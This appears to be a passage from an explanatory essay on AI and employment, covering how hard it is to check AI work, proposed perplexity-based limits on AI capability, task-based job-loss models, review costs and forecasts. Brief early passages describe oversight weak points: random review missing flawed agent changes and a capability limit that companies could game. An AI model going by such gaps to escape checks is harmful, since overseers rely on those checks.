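Mathematicians can check AI work better than most experts can because proof-checking software can confirm an argument that no human could have found. No such software can confirm that a proposed training method is safe, or that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is true. Researchers can use another AI system to check, but it may share the first one's weaknesses, as the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index did.

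The amount of work agents produce also makes it harder to check. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a company's training software in a day, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and researchers have time to examine ten changes chosen at random. Even if they would recognise every flaw they saw, there is about a 90% chance that they will examine none of the flawed changes. They could examine the riskiest changes instead, but they would need to know which those were.

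### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

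The proposal needs a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and doesn't require experts to grade anything, which helps if experts can no longer judge the work. But nobody's job is to predict the next word, so companies would still have to decide how much better than people a model with a given perplexity is.

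Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models kept getting better at AI research.

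## Job loss: from tasks done well to occupations replaced

Knowing whether AI matches experts is not enough to predict whether they will lose their jobs. Many predictions nonetheless assume that jobs will go because AI matches experts, or that they are safe because it falls short. AI could match accountants at every spreadsheet task while accounting firms kept all their staff, because cheaper accounts brought in more clients. Hiring could also fall even if AI failed half the time, because its failures were easy to spot and fix.

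A forecast about jobs therefore requires, in addition to test scores, estimates of which tasks AI takes over, how those tasks affect the rest of the job, what it costs to check AI's work, and how much more customers would buy at a lower price.

### What happens to the rest of the job

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans explains a version of this model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in 2019. Technology displaces people when machines take over their tasks, and it "reinstates" them when innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Higher productivity can also lower prices, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the tasks that remain.

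The number of jobs lost to automation depends heavily on how much more customers buy. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If that remaining work takes the same time per client as before, a firm must serve ten times as many clients to keep all its staff. If it serves three times as many, it needs only 30% of them. The remaining work could also grow. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend twice as long on each client's strategy, in which case the firm would need only five times as many clients to keep everyone.

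Counting automated tasks can give a misleading estimate of job loss, because tasks often depend on one another. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model that multiplies the quality of the essential tasks together, so one badly done task reduces the value of the others. He called it the O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to workers with a fixed amount of time, who can do their remaining tasks more carefully when a machine takes over one of them.

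For example, a lawyer has ten hours to divide between reviewing documents and planning strategy. Each task's quality rises in proportion to the time spent on it, and ten hours gives a perfect score of 1.

| Who reviews the documents | Quality of review | Quality of strategy | Quality of the whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| AI that is slightly worse than the lawyer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
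| AI that is much worse than the lawyer | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An AI that is slightly worse than a lawyer at document review can still improve the service, because it lets the lawyer concentrate on strategy. But if the AI is much worse, using it ruins the service however good the strategy is.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when AI automates part of their job, and that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) extend Acemoglu and Restrepo's model and reach a related result, that automation raises the reward for skill in the remaining tasks.

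This protection lasts only while at least one essential task needs a person. Gans warns that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the employer has an alternative to the worker. Employers may automate several tasks at once after years of little change, since automating one task affects how profitable it is to automate the next. Steady employment today is therefore weak evidence about employment over the next few years.

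### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect of automation on workers also depends on whether it removes the harder or the easier part of their job. They compare two US occupations that computers transformed.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly wage in 1980 | Hourly wage in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
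| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers rose by 175%. Autor and Thompson argue that software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the tracking and pricing calculations, leaving mostly counting and stocking. More people could do that, and the newcomers held wages down.

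The argument relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the remaining tasks, so nobody can hand the difficult ones to a colleague. It also assumes that demand responds strongly to lower prices. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks' jobs may have disappeared for the simpler reason that customers didn't want much more bookkeeping when it became cheaper.

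To test the idea more widely, they compared descriptions of 303 occupations written about four decades apart, using the specialised words in each task to estimate how much expertise it required. Wages rose by about 18% when the required expertise rose by one standard deviation, while employment fell by about 5% for each tenth of a standard deviation. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks also gained jobs.

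These results make it unlikely that the two kinds of clerk just happen to fit the theory. But changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that remain after adjusting for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation. The theory identifies a real influence on wages but can't predict what will happen to a particular profession.

The same task can be simple for one worker but expert work for another. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson give the example of basic coding, which may be routine for a senior software engineer but a junior developer's main skill. An AI system that does it well could raise the senior engineer's pay and make the junior developer less valuable. They also point out that AI can learn from examples, whereas earlier software needed explicit rules. AI may therefore take over expert tasks that people do by feel and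 can't fully explain.

If AI enables people with less training to do professionals' work, some professionals may face lower pay instead of unemployment. AI would have to bring those people up to standard on the whole job. In the biology trials, it brought novices up to standard on some written tests but not in the laboratory.

### When unreliable AI saves money

Employers can also save money with AI that often fails. Take a task that needs $420 of a professional's time. An AI attempt costs $10, and the professional spends $60 worth of time checking it. If the attempt fails, the professional starts again from scratch. When the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of delegating is:

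$10 + $60 + (1 − *p*) × $420

This is below $420 once the AI succeeds more than about 17% of the time (70 ÷ 420). If checking costs $240 because the professional has to repeat much of the analysis to find mistakes, the break-even success rate rises to about 60% (250 ÷ 420).

| AI's success rate | Average cost if checking costs $60 | Average cost if checking costs $240 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $448 | $628 |
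| 30% | $364 | $544 |
| 50% | $280 | $460 |
| 70% | $196 | $376 |
| 90% | $112 | $292 |

When its output is cheap to check, an AI system that fails half the time cuts the cost of a task by a third. It also reduces the cost of the professional's work from $420 to $270 per task. Six or seven people could then do the work of ten, and the firm would need about 56% more business to keep all ten busy.

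If checking were expensive, the same system would raise the cost by $40, and the firm would have no reason to use it. Experts are therefore best protected from replacement where checking a piece of work takes nearly as long as doing it. Programmers have less of this protection because automated tests catch many mistakes cheaply, although a maintainer still has to read the code.

Checking doesn't catch everything. If the AI fails half the time and the professional overlooks one failure in ten, 5% of all tasks go out with a hidden mistake. The firm spends a little less on redoing work because it doesn't redo those tasks, so its average cost is $259 before counting any damage from the mistakes. Delegating then saves money only if the average hidden mistake costs less than about $3,200 (the $161 saving per task ÷ 0.05). That may be true for a marketing report but not for a drug prescription.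 Professionals make mistakes too, which raises the limit somewhat, since only mistakes beyond those a professional would have made count against the AI.

### The same calculation with GDPval's figures

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation for OpenAI's GDPval tasks. On average, a professional's time cost $361 per task and $86 per review, while GPT-5's attempt cost less than a dollar. At these averages, a model has to succeed about 24% of the time to break even. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so using it would have raised costs by about 11%. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time and would have cut them by about 15%.

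GPT-5's saving rises to nearly 40% if the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. That figure is optimistic because Patwardhan and colleagues give every retry the same chance of success, and models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. But two other assumptions lower the estimate. They count an attempt as a failure whenever the judge preferred the professional's work, even though much of GPT-5's losing work was usable, and they assume that the professional gets no better at instructing the model after a failed attempt.

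Their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which appeared in about 2% of GPT-5's deliverables. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, about one task in 550 would go out with a catastrophic mistake. GPT-5 saved about $55 per task, so the saving would disappear if the missed mistakes cost more than about $30,000 each on average.

Better models save more, but the cost of review limits the savings. With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, the same tasks would cost about $140 each, not counting the price of the model. Even with a perfect model, each task would still cost $86 to review. As models improve, review makes up more of the cost, so employers have a growing incentive to skip it. Skipping review would remove both the work that keeps experts employed and the protection against rare, serious mistakes.

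### Licences and liability

The law can stop employers from skipping the review. If only a licensed auditor may sign a company's accounts, a firm needs an auditor however good its AI is. But the rule protects the person who signs more than the people who prepare the work. If AI cuts an auditor's work on a set of accounts from 40 hours to 10 hours of review, one auditor can sign four sets in the time one used to take. Unless demand grew, the firm could dismiss three-quarters of its auditors without breaking the rule.

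Liability affects employment by determining who pays for mistakes. A firm that has to compensate clients for hidden errors will check an AI system's work more carefully, or won't delegate to it at all. If the system's developer agreed to cover those losses, the same system might become worth using, and hiring could change even though the system's abilities had not.

### Amodei's warning and the economists' case

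The best-known warning about job losses comes from Amodei, who said in 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs (The Hill). He also predicted that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (凤凰网, 2026). To eliminate entry-level jobs, AI would need to do beginners' work more cheaply than they do, but it wouldn't need to match experts.

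In June 2026 Amodei argued that lasting job loss may be inherent to a technology that reproduces so many human mental abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that he proposed better data on displacement, incentives to keep people in work, and a universal basic income if demand for labour falls permanently. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) likewise separates steps that make sense now from those to keep ready in case conditions get worse. In November Amodei was still warning about entry-level jobs over the next five years (Puri, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*).

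Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he didn't see a significant effect of AI on the US labour market. This is compatible with Amodei's original forecast, because McCrory was describing the present and the forecast's five years run until 2030. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) nonetheless presents McCrory's statement as a refutation of the forecast.

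OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that "jobs doomerism is likely long-term wrong", according to The Hill. Both men have financial interests in how the public sees AI, so their arguments deserve more attention than their tone. According to Business Insider, as cited in the Chinese report, AI executives have begun to stress the benefits because their companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. A dramatic warning can also advertise a product's power.

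Economists who expect less disruption point out that demand grows, employers redesign jobs and new occupations appear. Gans cites bank tellers, whose work changed as cash machines spread and demand for banking expanded. Autor and Thompson note that US statistics didn't recognise "web designer" as a job before 1990 or "data scientist" before 2018. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new kinds of work create both additional jobs and new areas of expertise that command higher pay.

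But the people who lose their jobs often don't get the new ones. Autor and Thompson observe that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising after the Industrial Revolution's surge in productivity. They aren't sure that new expertise will appear quickly enough this time. So the economists' view of the long run and Amodei's view of the next decade could both be right.

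The main disagreement is whether people will have an advantage over AI at the new tasks. A cash machine couldn't learn to sell mortgages, so tellers could move into work the machine didn't do. If AI learns each new task as quickly and cheaply as people do, new tasks will create far fewer jobs than in the past. Historical evidence can't settle this, because no earlier machine could learn such a wide range of work.

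### When AI might match every profession

Forecasts of when AI will match professionals differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI has to do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

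Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%.

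This isn't a forecast of when jobs will disappear, because job losses could begin well before the milestone or be limited when it arrives. The milestone covers every occupation, so AI could replace people in many of them long before it can do the hardest one. The milestone also allows AI to cost five times as much as a person, and few employers would pay that unless the AI was much faster or better.

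The AI Futures Project's November forecast is far more aggressive than the panel's, giving AI a substantial chance of surpassing top experts at nearly everything before 2028. Part of the gap may come from newer evidence, since the panel answered before METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The panel also seems to have underestimated short-term progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 human hours with 80% reliability. METR's result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was already 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

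The more aggressive forecasters have also changed their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and two moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The project moved its dates only slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a few months before the large change in November. A student choosing a profession that takes ten years to learn can't rely on either forecast.

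### Who trains the next experts

Professions usually train experts by giving beginners simpler work and having senior colleagues correct it. AI competes with those beginners first. In the $420 task example, a junior employee might attempt the task for $150 and succeed 70% of the time, while the AI succeeds 50% of the time. In either case, a senior professional checks the attempt for $60 and redoes it if it failed.

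| Who makes the first attempt | Attempt and check | Average cost of redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior employee | $210 | $126 | $336 |
| AI | $70 | $210 | $280 |

The AI is worse than the junior employee and much worse than the senior one, but using it saves $56 per task. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) similarly shows in theory that a senior job can survive while AI eliminates the less expert role below it. The weaker employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fits this pattern, though it doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

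The $56 does not include the value of what the junior employee learns. A firm might accept the extra cost to have an expert in ten years, but a competitor could then hire that expert without paying for the training. Firms therefore have a reason to cut junior jobs even if they will all need experienced people later.

The resulting shortage would take years to appear. In a profession with 1,000 experts who each work for 25 years after qualifying, 40 retire every year. If training takes eight years and half of all beginners qualify, the profession has to hire 80 beginners a year to replace them. If it cuts hiring to 40, the number of experts doesn't change for eight years. After that, 20 qualify each year while 40 retire, and a decade later the profession has 800 experts. Hiring more beginners at that point would take another eight years to produce more experts.

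How much the shortage of experts matters depends on how soon AI can replace them. If that happens within a few years, customers won't notice the shortage, but the graduates who couldn't find work will still be harmed. If it takes until 2050, professions could run short of people to check AI's work, which would make checking more expensive and AI less profitable to use.

Employers could have beginners check AI's work instead of doing the simpler tasks themselves, but beginners may not recognise its mistakes. Novices in the biology trials had the same difficulty. The think tank Third Way wants more apprenticeships, The Hill reports. Public money could cover some of their cost, which individual firms have reason to avoid. Capable AI agents have been available for less time than it takes to train a specialist, so nobody yet knows whether people who learn a profession alongside them will become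 as good at it as people who learned without them.
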